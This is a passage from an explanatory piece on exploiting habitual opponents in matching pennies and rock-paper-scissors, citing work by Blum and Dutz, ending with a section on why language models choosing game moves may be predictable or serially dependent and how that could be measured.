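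The second habit resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. The player exploits it by no longer using one action, because the opponent keeps preparing for that action and the player beats the preparation every time. The third habit has some experimental support. Blum and Dutz cite a study in which people playing rock-paper-scissors tended to repeat a move after winning and to go on to the next one after losing.

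An opponent who plays the action that would have done best against the player's whole history is harder to exploit. The bound against this opponent includes a term of order 3ⁿ, because the player must repeat each action often enough to outweigh everything that came before. If the opponent looks back over only a fixed number of rounds, the bound grows much more slowly.

Predicting an opponent is not always enough to profit. An opponent who always plays the same action is perfectly predictable, but a player who can't see the results has no way to learn what beats that action. The player may also be unable to tell two habits apart. Someone who always picks the best reply in rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst reply in a version with the winners reversed, so no method can guarantee a profit against both.

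These results apply only to opponents who follow a habit without exception, and Blum and Dutz leave habits with some randomness to future work. People are rarely so consistent. If a matching pennies player chooses heads and tails equally often but repeats the last choice only 42% of the time, as in the example of the male server, an opponent who always expects a switch wins 58% of rounds.

### Language models

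A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word), based on the text so far. The program that runs the model either takes the most likely word or draws one at random. If it always takes the most likely word, the text the model has received in principle determines its moves in a game. An opponent with a copy of the model and the same text could then predict every move and win every round of matching pennies.

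Drawing at random removes that certainty, but the probabilities may still be wrong. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, an opponent who knows this wins 60% of rounds. The probabilities can also change with earlier moves, because those moves are part of the model's input, so its choices may be serially dependent even if the program's random numbers are perfect. An opponent with a copy of the model could read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from thousands of rounds, as researchers must do with tennis players.

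A program can avoid some of these problems by asking the model only for the mixture and using a separate random number generator to make the draw. This removes serial dependence as long as the mixture stays the same, but the mixture still has to suit the payoffs, and the guard's fair coin did not. This reasoning only suggests possible weaknesses. Measuring how far a particular model departs from minimax play would require the same tests of success rates and serial dependence, with enough rounds to detect small errors, as well as matches against an adaptive opponent.
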